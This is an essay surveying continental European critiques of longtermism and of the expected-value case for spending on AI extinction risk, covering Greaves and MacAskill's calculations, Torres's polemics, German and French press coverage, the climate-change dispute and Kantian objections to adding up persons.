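# Continental European Critiques of Longtermism and of the Utilitarian Case for AI Extinction Risk

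## The longtermist case for AI risk and its European critics

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Philosophers at Oxford named it around 2017, and its defenders have used it to argue that governments and donors should spend far more on preventing human extinction, above all from artificial intelligence. Since 2021, philosophers, theologians, social theorists and newspaper columnists in Germany, France, the Low Countries and elsewhere in continental Europe have attacked that argument. They mostly object to its reasoning, which adds up the well-being of enormous numbers of people who do not exist yet. It is often hard to tell whether they also doubt the danger, partly because the argument combines several claims, and a critic can reject some while accepting others.

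### From bednets to the far future

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Its standard example is distributing antimalarial bednets, which saves a life for roughly $4,000. Longtermists extend this method to everyone who will ever live.

The current academic definition of longtermism is modest. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) treat improving the far future as "a key moral priority" among others. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the much bolder claim that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future, meaning everything from about a century onwards. This view is called strong longtermism, and it is usually what critics mean when they write simply "longtermism".

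The argument needs three premises, one of which is that future people count as much as present ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, William MacAskill illustrated this with a hiker who drops some glass on a trail and knows that someone will cut themselves on it in a hundred years. The delay does not seem to excuse leaving the glass there. Economists would call this premise a zero rate of pure time preference. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument would fail with even a modest positive rate.

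Another premise is that there may be very many future people. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth alone if it supports a billion at a time for a billion years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he estimates 10⁵⁸ or more if computers across reachable space run human minds.

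The last premise is that people today can affect whether those lives happen and how they go. This is doubtful for most actions, because their effects fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill agree that far-future effects "wash out" in many decisions. Extinction is their clearest exception. It is permanent, and humanity will probably last a very long time if it survives the next few dangerous centuries, so even a small change in the odds of extinction now has a lasting effect.

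Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The wording matters to the critics because "intelligent life that began on Earth" need not be *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom thinks a species that had redesigned itself beyond recognition might count as a success, and that permanently ruling out such a change might be an existential catastrophe. This reflects transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Longtermists have not agreed on a definition, and Greaves (2023) surveys several rival versions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

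Getting from the premises to a spending decision requires a way to compare options. Longtermists normally use expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. To assign those values, they often assume total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better. With 10¹⁶ possible lives, this method values cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives. Bostrom derives a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for impartial altruists and says that it has no absolute validity. His critics seldom repeat this qualification. Some longtermists would not go even as far as Bostrom. Forethought's *Beyond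 Existential Risk* disputes the idea that a strong longtermist should work on existential risk alone.

### A trillion lives for $100

Greaves and MacAskill apply their longtermist argument to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They see two ways it could go badly. A system that keeps improving itself might take power to pursue its own aims, and kill or permanently suppress human beings. Or an authoritarian state might develop superintelligence first and use it to entrench its ideology permanently.

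1. The future holds, in expectation, at least 10²⁴ lives.
2. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century is 0.1%.
3. Careful spending of $1 billion would avert the catastrophe in 1% of the cases in which it would otherwise happen.
4. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, so the $1 billion lowers the risk by one part in 100,000.
5. That part of 10²⁴ is 10¹⁹ lives. There are ten million hundreds in a billion, so each $100 does as much good as saving 10¹² lives, or one trillion.

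Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100.

These inputs vary considerably in quality. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the size of the future from a set of scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ lives (humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species) to 10⁴⁵ (digital minds fill the Milky Way). The scenarios differ so much in size that the average depends almost entirely on the largest one a person takes seriously. A 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the whole galaxy contributes 10³² lives to the average. By that standard 10²⁴ is cautious, though they also repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust it. The 0.1% is also cautious, since the median answer in a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. The 1% that $1 billion supposedly buys has no comparable support. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on this point, and they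 list such cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest parts of their case.

| Lives at stake | Benefit per $100 of AI safety work, in lives saved | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as much |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million times as much |
| 10¹⁴ (no space settlement, no digital minds) | 100 | 4,000 times as much |
| 8 billion (only people alive now) | 0.008 | about a third as much |

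The first three benefit figures are Greaves and MacAskill's. The last row, which is the most informative, applies their formula to the world's present population only. Bednets then do three times as much good as AI safety if the risk is the deliberately low 0.1%, but AI safety does sixteen times as much good as bednets if it is the surveyed researchers' 5%. Both results assume that the guess about what $1 billion buys is right. So only someone who thinks the risk is small needs to count future people to favor AI safety over bednets.

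Yannick Fritz garbles this calculation in *Philosophy Against the Present* (2023), an essay for Umbau, a publication of the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design. Fritz gives the probability of an AI catastrophe as 0.001% and says that spending $1 billion would lower it by 1%. But 0.001% is already the reduction, so Fritz counts the 1% twice. The figures as printed yield ten billion lives per $100, a hundredth of the trillion that Fritz reports. The footnote adds to the confusion by citing the 2019 version of the paper, in which Greaves and MacAskill assumed only 10¹⁵ future people, as the forum post *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* records.

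Bostrom also makes an arithmetic error, in a passage that the Munich historian Roland Wenzlhuemer quotes as a plain statement of longtermist logic in an essay for the research centre global dis:connect. Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. He writes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, so he understates the value by a factor of ten billion.

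Neither mistake changes a conclusion. Even with 10¹⁴ future lives, Fritz's misread figures would put AI safety forty times ahead of bednets. A defender can call this robustness, but to a critic it looks more like an argument that no measurement could weaken. The dispute over tiny probabilities starts from this objection.

### Danger, badness and unlived lives

The longtermist case contains at least three claims: that AI could cause human extinction, that extinction would be very bad, and that it would be bad mainly because of the future lives it would prevent. Critics often treat these as a single claim, to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

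Whether AI could cause extinction depends on machines, companies and states and not on any theory of value, so refuting utilitarianism would not change the danger. The claim that extinction would be very bad is a moral one, but people with very different moral views can accept it, since extinction would presumably kill everyone. Only the claim about future lives that would never be lived is distinctive of the longtermist argument in its utilitarian form.

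Derek Parfit, the British philosopher from whom longtermists took much of their population ethics, devised a case in 1984 that isolates the question of how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe some people survive. Bostrom quotes it at length. The case compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years and only the war that kills everyone would deprive humanity of all that time. A person can side with the majority and still think both wars monstrous and make great sacrifices to prevent either.

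Few critics notice that Greaves and MacAskill's AI example does not depend on counting unlived lives as a loss. They discuss it among futures in which humanity's successors are numerous whatever happens. They accept that some people hold a "person-affecting" view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that on such a view the absence of future generations harms no one. The case for tracking asteroids may then fail. They argue that the case for AI safety survives, because an AI that took over would probably go on to settle space with a vast workforce, perhaps of conscious machines. Work done now would therefore affect how well the members of this large future population live.

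This reply has some force, but it covers less ground than it seems to. In a takeover the workforce might consist almost entirely of AIs, so it matters a lot whether such systems can have lives that go well or badly. Greaves and MacAskill think it plausible that they can, but many of the European critics deny it. Who wins would also affect which people (or machines) exist, and on the narrowest person-affecting views two such futures cannot be compared at all. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss those views as implausible. The reply also gives people who object to aggregation no reason to stop objecting, because it still relies on adding up benefits and harms to different people so that many small or unlikely ones can outweigh a grave one.

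### Grounds without utilitarianism

Longtermists have tried to answer that objector too. Greaves and MacAskill end with an argument for non-consequentialists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results. They argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They say that deciding where to donate or which career to take is such a case. Their example of a morality that ignores the stakes is Kant's refusal to allow a lie even to save a friend's life. Their principle leaves room for absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture, and they deny that long-term benefits could have justified the guillotine.

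They also anticipate the reply that tiny benefits to each of very many people never add up to a duty. By that logic, they answer, a Briton in the Second World War had no duty to fight, and nobody today has a duty to vote or to cut their emissions, since the expected benefit to any other person is tiny. This answer is good but limited. In a footnote prompted by a referee, they concede that in none of these cases does the agent pass over identified people whom they could have saved. Someone who moves money from bednets to AI safety may be passing over such people.

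Other grounds are less abstract. Toby Ord, another Oxford longtermist, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that each generation inherits the work of earlier ones and can repay that debt only to later ones. Another argument rests on costs and benefits. The forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* argued that extinction risks might not be the top priority if future people are not counted. A reader replied that strong longtermism is not needed to justify doing far more than the world does now, because reducing existential risk would save lives more cheaply than the best global health charities at any cost below $234 billion per percentage point. At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious rate, a percentage point costs $1 trillion, which is why the last row of the table came out below bednets. This disagreement is about how large the risk is and how much it costs to reduce,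 not about population ethics.

### Who the critics are

"Continental" can refer to a place or to a philosophical tradition, and the two often don't coincide. Many philosophers in Munich or Amsterdam work in the same analytic style as their colleagues in Oxford. Phenomenology and critical theory, which English speakers call continental philosophy, have had American practitioners for generations. Many German critics set Hans Jonas's ethics of the future against longtermism, and Jonas wrote that work in German after two decades of teaching in New York. Bostrom, whom these critics attack, is Swedish. It therefore makes sense to define continental European critics by the public debate they belong to, and to include anyone who works on the European mainland or writes mainly for readers there, in whatever tradition.

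Fritz's essay passes that test, though its sources are mixed. Fritz draws on German scholars such as Janina Loh to discuss transhumanism, but uses John Rawls, an American, and Bernard Williams, an Englishman, to argue against utilitarianism. Fritz also uses two English-language bloggers to argue against longtermist probabilities. Theodor Adorno, the critical theorist from Frankfurt, appears only in the conclusion.

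Fritz also relies on two Americans whom European critics often cite. One is Alice Crary, a moral philosopher at the New School in New York, who wrote "Against 'Effective Altruism'" (*Radical Philosophy*, 2021) and *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023). Fritz adopts her charge, from the 2021 essay, that effective altruists sustain the institutions that cause the problems they try to relieve.

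Émile Torres is American but has a doctorate from Leibniz University Hannover. Torres spent about a decade as a transhumanist and longtermist before turning against both, and a good part of the European criticism draws on two polemics Torres published in 2021, in Aeon and Current Affairs. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres also coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements that they treat as one "bundle": transhumanism; extropianism, an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism; singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligence will soon transform everything; cosmism, which looks to a future of merged humans and machines in space; rationalism, in the sense of an online community devoted to better reasoning; effective altruism; and longtermism. Gebru and Torres (2024) trace the drive to build human-level AI back to Anglo-American eugenics and urge researchers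 to build systems for defined tasks instead.

The "TESCREAL" label has spread widely but explains rather little. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan objects that those who use it treat people with quite different beliefs as a single movement and mistake philosophers' thought experiments for plans. Asterisk, which published the piece, is close to effective altruism, but the objection has force because a donor who buys bednets has little in common with someone who hopes to upload their mind.

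Torres's position is also narrower than the polemics suggest. In August 2022 Torres published "How AI could accidentally extinguish mankind" in the Washington Post, and has since called for a moratorium on developing advanced AI. But Torres rejects the weight that longtermists put on lives that would never be lived. Torres holds that if humanity died out without violence, for example because people chose to have fewer children, nothing inherently bad would have happened.

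## How the dispute reached the European press, 2021–2023

Torres's two polemics of 2021 reached the German press within months, and journalists in Germany and France were still drawing on Torres two years later. European readers therefore tended to encounter longtermism and the case against it in the same article.

### From Current Affairs to Der Spiegel

In the earlier polemic, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres asked why Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and now funds research on existential risk, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk short of a runaway scenario. Torres first considered self-interest, since the super-rich will suffer least from a warming planet and many have prepared an escape. Peter Thiel has a retreat in New Zealand, and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman estimated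 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of "apocalypse insurance". Torres thought self-interest might be part of the explanation but saw longtermism as a deeper reason.

The second polemic, "Against Longtermism", appeared in the online magazine Aeon on 19 October 2021. In it, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" and complained that few people outside elite universities and Silicon Valley had heard of it. Within days, users of the discussion site MetaFilter were arguing about the article in a thread titled *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), Bostrom's phrase for the worst catastrophes of the past. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed how much influence the movement had, arguing that a couple of billionaires had given a few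 million dollars to sympathetic organisations, which hardly amounted to changing the world.

On 7 November, nineteen days after Torres's Aeon essay, Christian Stöcker (2021) asked in *Einflussreiche Philosophie im Silicon Valley* whether longtermism was salvation or a danger. Stöcker teaches at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, and the piece was part of his regular column on Der Spiegel's website. A forum user, frank r, summarised the column for other effective altruists in *frank r's shortform* and believed it was the first mention of longtermism in a major German outlet. According to that summary, Stöcker agreed that short-term thinking is a big problem in society but criticised the movement, partly because he thought it neglected climate change, and cited Torres's essay.

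Later critics picked up Stöcker's passage on the motives of longtermism's ultra-rich backers. He asked whether they like it mainly because it seems to excuse them from dealing with the suffering and the "existential dangers" of the present, so that they can get on with their hobbies. Torres had set this explanation aside in July as the shallower one. It may be true of some donors, but it does not weaken the argument for longtermism, since people can fund a sound idea for bad reasons.

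Stöcker's use of "existential" matters because much of the later quarrel about climate change comes from people using the word in two senses. In ordinary German and English, an existential danger threatens somebody's existence or livelihood, as climate change obviously does. In Bostrom's technical sense, it has to threaten all of humanity's future.

### MacAskill's book and the fall of FTX

Longtermism became headline news in the English-speaking world in 2022. The Conversation's *Longtermism* (2022) dates the change to August, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* to heavy media coverage. Elon Musk endorsed the book and called longtermism a close match for his own philosophy. Critics quoted the endorsement for years, and it probably did the book more harm than good in Europe.

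European academics also took notice, some of them in English. In *What We Owe The Future*, a review for the American journal Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Krister Bykvist wrote from Stockholm that MacAskill builds on three "innocent-looking" claims, which are milder versions of the premises behind strong longtermism. Hardly anyone in this dispute rejects those claims as they stand, but critics object to how longtermists combine them.

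Jürgen Neubauer's German translation of MacAskill's book, *Was wir der Zukunft schulden*, followed in 2023. The Berlin weekly *Der Freitag* promoted it on a page run in cooperation with the publisher, Siedler, with a selection of "voices from the net", some of them left in English. The edition carries praise from the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman, who calls MacAskill one of the most important living philosophers and the book his magnum opus. Bregman is popular in Germany as well as the Netherlands, so this was a real endorsement from the continent, although it was a promotional quote and contained no argument.

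In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among the largest backers of effective altruism, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Fritz, in the Umbau essay, still credits the Centre for Effective Altruism with $46 billion in committed funding. That figure is a 2021 estimate of what all the movement's donors might give, and more than a third of it was the paper wealth of Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. Crary gives a more useful measure of scale, reporting that groups affiliated with the movement came to direct over $400 million a year.

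FTX has some bearing on expected value as a guide to action, though none on whether AI is dangerous. Bankman-Fried had explained in public how far he would follow expected value. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would take it and keep taking it, with a caveat about whether the second world was really separate from the first. Each round raises the expected number of worlds by 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is up by 22%, but the probability that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Critics therefore had a real example of someone who would accept near-certain ruin for a higher expected value.

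The scandal hurt the movement's reputation for a long time. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, nescio13 (2026) remarked that effective altruists could "show their faces in polite society anew" only now that the flotation of the AI company Anthropic promised a great deal of new money for charity.

### Two open letters

Most European journalists had little reason to write about human extinction from AI before March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which Elon Musk signed, warned of propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace human ones. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should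 be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Neither letter's argument depends on the number of future lives, so someone who cares only about people alive today could consistently sign both. But the second letter gives some support to critics who accuse the field of neglecting climate change, because it names AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention climate change.

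European writers nevertheless explained the letters by pointing to longtermism. This was reasonable as intellectual history, because longtermists had funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk and few readers knew it. But the explanation risked misleading readers, who could easily conclude that the fear was groundless after learning that it came from a disreputable source.

In *An odd and peculiar ideology* (2023), Esther Menhard interviewed Torres for netzpolitik.org, a donation-funded German digital rights site, which published the conversation in German and English on 30 April. Menhard introduced Musk as a man who funds organisations to fight an AI that is "supposedly" threatening humanity, and mentioned the pause letter. Torres then named two dangers in longtermism.

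The first danger, Torres argued, is that longtermism makes present problems look trivial. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty, but an action that affects only 0.0001% of 10⁵⁸ future people affects 10⁵² people. Anyone who simply compares the two numbers will neglect the poor. The second danger is violence. Torres argued that utopian movements have often killed for the sake of a perfect future, and that a believer who thought utopia was close might decide to kill "five, ten, maybe a million" people who stood in its way. Torres gave no case of a longtermist doing so, and presented this as a worry about what the right individual might do in the right situation.

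Torres also said in the interview that longtermists expect superintelligence either to annihilate everyone almost at once or to carry humanity to utopia, and that this vision drives much of the research at OpenAI and DeepMind. Torres did not say whether a superintelligence really could kill everyone. Eight months earlier, Torres had warned in the Washington Post that it could, but a reader of the interview would not have guessed this. The editors' subheading for part of the conversation, "The phantasma of superintelligence", suggested that the danger was imaginary.

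Soon afterwards, Julian Müller, then a doctoral student in practical theology at Tübingen, wrote about the subject for feinschwarz, an online magazine of Catholic theology. In *KI wird uns alle umbringen!* ("AI will kill us all!", 2023), he set out to explain the intellectual background of "the current excitement". He did not intend the title as a warning. One of his web references is dated 5 June, six days after the extinction statement.

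Müller reads longtermism as a disguised philosophy of history that would have astonished even Hegel. Industrial modernity is the thesis, the present crises are the antithesis, and a humanity that has transcended itself and settled space is the synthesis. He contrasts this with the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner, for whom the future remains dark. The comparison with Hegel is partly right, because longtermists do tend to think that humanity will last a very long time if it gets through the present bottleneck. But Hegel's synthesis is inevitable, while longtermists see a reason to spend money on preventing extinction because they worry that theirs may never arrive.

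Müller writes little about AI itself. He says longtermists have built up superintelligence as the number one threat, and asks in brackets whether "puffed up" would be the better word. His reason is that the consequences of climate change are largely scientifically certain, while the risks of AI are not. He does not discuss how an AI might threaten anyone, or why researchers who are not longtermists had signed the letters.

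In August 2023 the news agency AFP sent out a report from Paris that was printed by newspapers far outside Europe. Hürriyet Daily News ran a shorter version, *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, and the Taipei Times ran a fuller one. AFP wrote that longtermism had helped to frame the AI debate around extinction, and that critics thought this distracted from data theft and biased algorithms. The critics it quoted were Torres and Gebru. Torres said that the end of the world is more captivating than "Kenyan workers getting paid US$1.32 an hour", and that although there were true believers, profit motivated much of the talk of extinction. By then Torres had moved much closer to Stöcker's explanation.

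AFP found a better illustration of Torres's second danger than the one Torres had given Menhard. In March a Twitter user had asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, how many people could die to prevent it. Yudkowsky answered that enough people had to survive "to form a viable reproductive population", because that would leave a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the message. The shocking reply fits the charge that a large enough future can justify almost any sacrifice. It is weaker as evidence about why people fear AI, because Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to kill everyone now living, and most of his alarm would remain even if nobody ever reached the stars.

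AFP was less careful with its facts, writing that Bostrom ran the Future of Life Institute at the University of Oxford. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute there. The Future of Life Institute is the separate American body that organised the pause letter, so anyone who knew about the letter would have taken Bostrom for its publisher. AFP also quoted no interview with a defender of longtermism, only old posts and statements by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Like Menhard and Müller, it named Musk and left out Bankman-Fried, although FTX had collapsed less than a year earlier.

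These articles leave it unclear whether longtermists want to build superintelligence or stop it. In March 2023 the Lisbon business school AESE circulated a Portuguese bulletin, *Três visões morais que fascinam Silicon Valley*, which treats "hard" longtermism as one of three doctrines that present investment in AI, fertility start-ups or space travel as a moral priority. AFP wrote that longtermists are bound to oppose a dangerous superintelligence whatever the consequences. Both can be true, on Torres's account to Menhard, because someone who expects the machine to bring either utopia or annihilation may badly want it and also be terrified of getting it wrong. However, the trillion lives that Greaves and MacAskill calculate come from spending on safety, so their figure is not a reason to build the system sooner.

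### Do longtermists belittle climate change?

Stöcker, Müller, Fritz and Torres all make this accusation. *The grand plan*, published by the German technology site heise online, states the underlying fact fairly neutrally: effective altruists do not class climate change as an existential threat because it is unlikely to make humanity extinct. The threats they do class as existential include nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, a supervolcano and an out-of-control superintelligence.

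In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from AI, which makes the risk from AI about a hundred times greater. He acknowledges that both figures are personal judgements.

Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is only the probability of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. It sounds dismissive if the reader takes it for a measure of how bad climate change will be. Torres told Menhard that warming will probably kill tens of millions of people and displace hundreds of millions, but Ord's figure doesn't count those harms.

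If we count only the eight billion people now alive, and assume for simplicity that an existential catastrophe would kill them all, Ord's figure for climate change comes to 8 million expected deaths. Torres expects tens of millions from warming that falls well short of extinction, so a measure confined to existential risk misses most of the harm. To that extent the critics are right. But Ord's 1 in 10 for AI comes to 800 million expected deaths, far more than either climate figure. If the risk from AI is instead the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use, the expected deaths from AI fall to 8 million, and climate change is the worse problem.

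As in the comparison with bednets, the ranking depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, even for someone who ignores future generations. Where the next euro should go also depends on how much others already spend and what the money can achieve.

Müller and Fritz would object to comparing the two probabilities, because climate science rests on measurements while the figure for AI rests on opinion. This is a fair complaint about Ord's 1 in 10, which lacks the support that a climate model's output has, but it does not show that the true figure is small. Müller has in mind the certainty that warming is happening and kills people. Nobody is as certain that it will kill everyone, and the estimate for climate change is low partly because scientists know so much about it.

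Fritz raises another objection, which I expect longtermists to find harder to answer. It comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in Britain, who argue that a field searching for the one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They want the field to study the processes that, in combination, make extinction more likely. Climate change might never kill everyone by itself, but it could still contribute a great deal to extinction by causing famines and wars that leave states unable to cope with another hazard. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change alone would leave out this contribution. Ord accepts part of the point, since he discusses hazards that raise other risks, but people remember and quote the separate figures for each hazard.

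Müller quotes the Aeon essay, in which Torres says that, seen from the cosmos, a warming that killed three quarters of humanity would be like a toe stubbed at the age of two and remembered at ninety. No longtermist wrote this, but Bostrom's description of the World Wars as "mere ripples" is close enough to make it a fair parody. He acknowledged in the same passage how tragic such events are for the people they strike, but he can hardly complain when Europeans find him callous.

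### Beckstead and the drowning child

The other common charge rests on one passage in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the American philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. Beckstead was considering the "ripple effects" of saving a life, meaning all its later consequences. Because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more, he thought that saving a life there might do more for later generations. He wrote that lives in rich and poor countries matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards. But it now seemed more plausible to him that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country".

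Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, argued in 1972 that distance does not lessen the duty to help. He compared ignoring a distant famine to walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. According to Müller, Beckstead openly recommends letting Singer's child drown if it comes from the global South. Müller adds that longtermists need economic growth and inventions to ward off a super-AI, and that such children contribute little to either.

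Beckstead compared two rescues and judged one more valuable. In Singer's pond there is only one child to save, so nothing in Beckstead's comparison suggests walking past the child. Müller added the remark about super-AI, which is odd because growth and invention in rich countries would also bring about a superintelligence.

The critics also give too little weight to Beckstead's qualification "other things being equal". Fritz quotes Beckstead accurately but stops just before that phrase, and presents as a conclusion what Beckstead said seemed more plausible. In practice, the costs of saving lives are very unequal. A bednet charity saves a life for roughly $4,000, while the British health service has long been willing to pay £20,000 or more for an additional year of healthy life. At that rate, saving a young adult in Britain costs well over a hundred times as much as saving a child with bednets.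 The ripple effects would have to be larger by the same factor before a donor should prefer the British patient, and Beckstead gives no such figure in the passage.

The passage is still hard to defend outright, because it implies that when the costs are equal, a rescuer should prefer the richer person, regardless of how much either of them wants to live. Fritz points out that this treats a country's low productivity as a fact about its people, whatever caused it. If colonial rule or unfair trade kept a country poor, its inhabitants would then also get lower priority for rescue because of that earlier harm. Müller makes a similar objection about climate change, that the people whose lives seem to count for less are already dying from warming they did little to cause. Both objections would have been more persuasive without the drowning child, which neither needs.

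### What Europeans added

Most of the argument in these articles came from English-language texts, and from Torres above all. Stöcker cited Torres's Aeon essay, Müller quoted both Torres and Stöcker, Fritz relied on Torres, Menhard interviewed Torres, and AFP got its main quotations directly from Torres. Stöcker's column is the only text about longtermism in the 23 footnotes of Müller's essay that was first written in German.

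This dependence on Torres made the European debate look broader than it was. Five publications agreed that longtermism trivialises climate change, but nearly all of them took the charge from Torres. The European articles also mostly repeated the attack on longtermism without Torres's own warnings about AI.

The Germans did add ideas about what people should do instead. Müller ends with the climate activists of the Last Generation, who were gluing themselves to German roads at the time, and with the Jesuit priest Jörg Alt, who joined them out of Christian conviction. He sees their protest as solidarity with people whom others would let drown, and contrasts it with speculation about humanity's potential from the safety of an Oxford post. He also borrows the idea of an "imperial mode of living" from the political scientists Ulrich Brand and Markus Wissen, who argue that everyday comfort in rich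 countries depends on using up labour and nature elsewhere. On that view, philanthropists cannot solve the problem with their money, because their wealth is part of it. In October 2023 Anna-Verena Nosthoff and Felix Maschewski went further in the Swiss magazine Republik, analysing longtermism as an ideology.

The French debate was smaller. AFP wrote from Paris but based its report on two critics from the English-speaking debate. L'Amorce, a French animal-ethics review, published François Jaquet's translation from English of a defence of effective altruism by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell was answering a collection of hostile essays about the movement's work for animals, and he mentions longtermism only to note that the collection ridicules it without discussing it. As late as June 2026, the French journal Futuribles introduced Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism* (2026)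 by describing the movement as "still little-known" and its controversies as belonging particularly to the United States. French philosophers had written a lot about technology and catastrophe, but mostly before longtermism existed.

The Dutch debate, too, was often in English. The Amsterdam philosopher Eric Schliesser, who blogs as nescio13, describes himself as a critic of MacAskill's longtermism but not of his effective altruism. In November 2026 he compared effective altruists' new charitable money to winning a hand of whist on the Titanic. He complained that a British newspaper had interviewed MacAskill without asking how far effective altruists were responsible for rushing humanity towards mass extinction.

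## Kantian objections: persons cannot be added up

A European objection to adding up human lives, much older than Torres's polemics, comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that a person is not an amount of anything. If he was right, the longtermist calculation multiplies a probability by a total that does not exist. Much of the work building on this idea concerns climate change, human enhancement or the ethics of risk, so we need to examine carefully how far it applies to the case for AI safety.

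### Price and dignity

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) distinguishes what has a price from what has a dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it, and dignity if it has no equivalent. For Kant, only morality and the beings capable of it have dignity. This distinction yields the following argument against longtermism.

1. To add things up, one needs a common unit in which some amount of one thing can stand in for another.
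2. Anything that can stand in for another in this way has an equivalent, and therefore a price.
3. Persons have dignity and no equivalent.
4. So the worth of persons has no total, and a future with 10²⁴ people does not contain more of it than a future with eight billion.

A longtermist will reply that Kant was comparing persons with things. No amount of gold can replace a person, but two people might still be worth twice as much as one. Saying that each person has infinite value does not answer this reply. Ralf Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, points out that infinite or incomparable values can at best stop people from trading persons against mere things. One person's dignity could still be measured against another's, so nothing would rule out trading one person for two. Bader, who works at Fribourg in Switzerland, quotes the American philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that if Kant had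 held such a view, he would have told people to minimise the use of humanity simply as a means.

Bader therefore denies that dignity is a value. On his reading of Kant, only states of affairs can be good, because to be good is to be something an agent should bring about. A person already exists before anyone acts, and limits what others may do. Dignity is a status that others must respect, rather than something they should produce more of. This status determines whom people must take into account when they test a maxim, the principle they act on, by asking whether everyone could act on it. On this view, it is confused to ask how much dignity a settled galaxy would hold, because more people would not mean more dignity, much as a country with more citizens does not have more citizenship.

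The reply about gold does not defeat this version, which has odd consequences for AI. Bader argues that dignity depends on the capacity to act morally, and that setting goals and reasoning about how to reach them is not enough. A Kantian therefore can't dismiss Bostrom's digital minds just because they run on computers. But a superintelligence that only calculated, however well, would have only what Kant calls a price, and a galaxy full of such machines would contain no persons. Bader also notes that an animal that kills a person does not infringe that person's dignity. The same presumably applies to a machine without moral capacity. If so, the people who built and released the AI would be responsible for the wrong in an extinction it caused.

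German constitutional law comes close to forbidding the state to add up lives. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects of an operation to rescue others, and that it made no difference how little time the passengers had left. They did not decide whether the constitution could require such a sacrifice to repel an attack aimed at destroying the political community. Extinction would destroy every political community, so the ruling leaves open the case that most interests longtermists.

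The Catholic Church teaches a similar prohibition on different grounds. *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, says that every human being has infinite dignity because God created and loves them. This includes infants and people with severe dementia, who are hard to include in an account based on moral capacity. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

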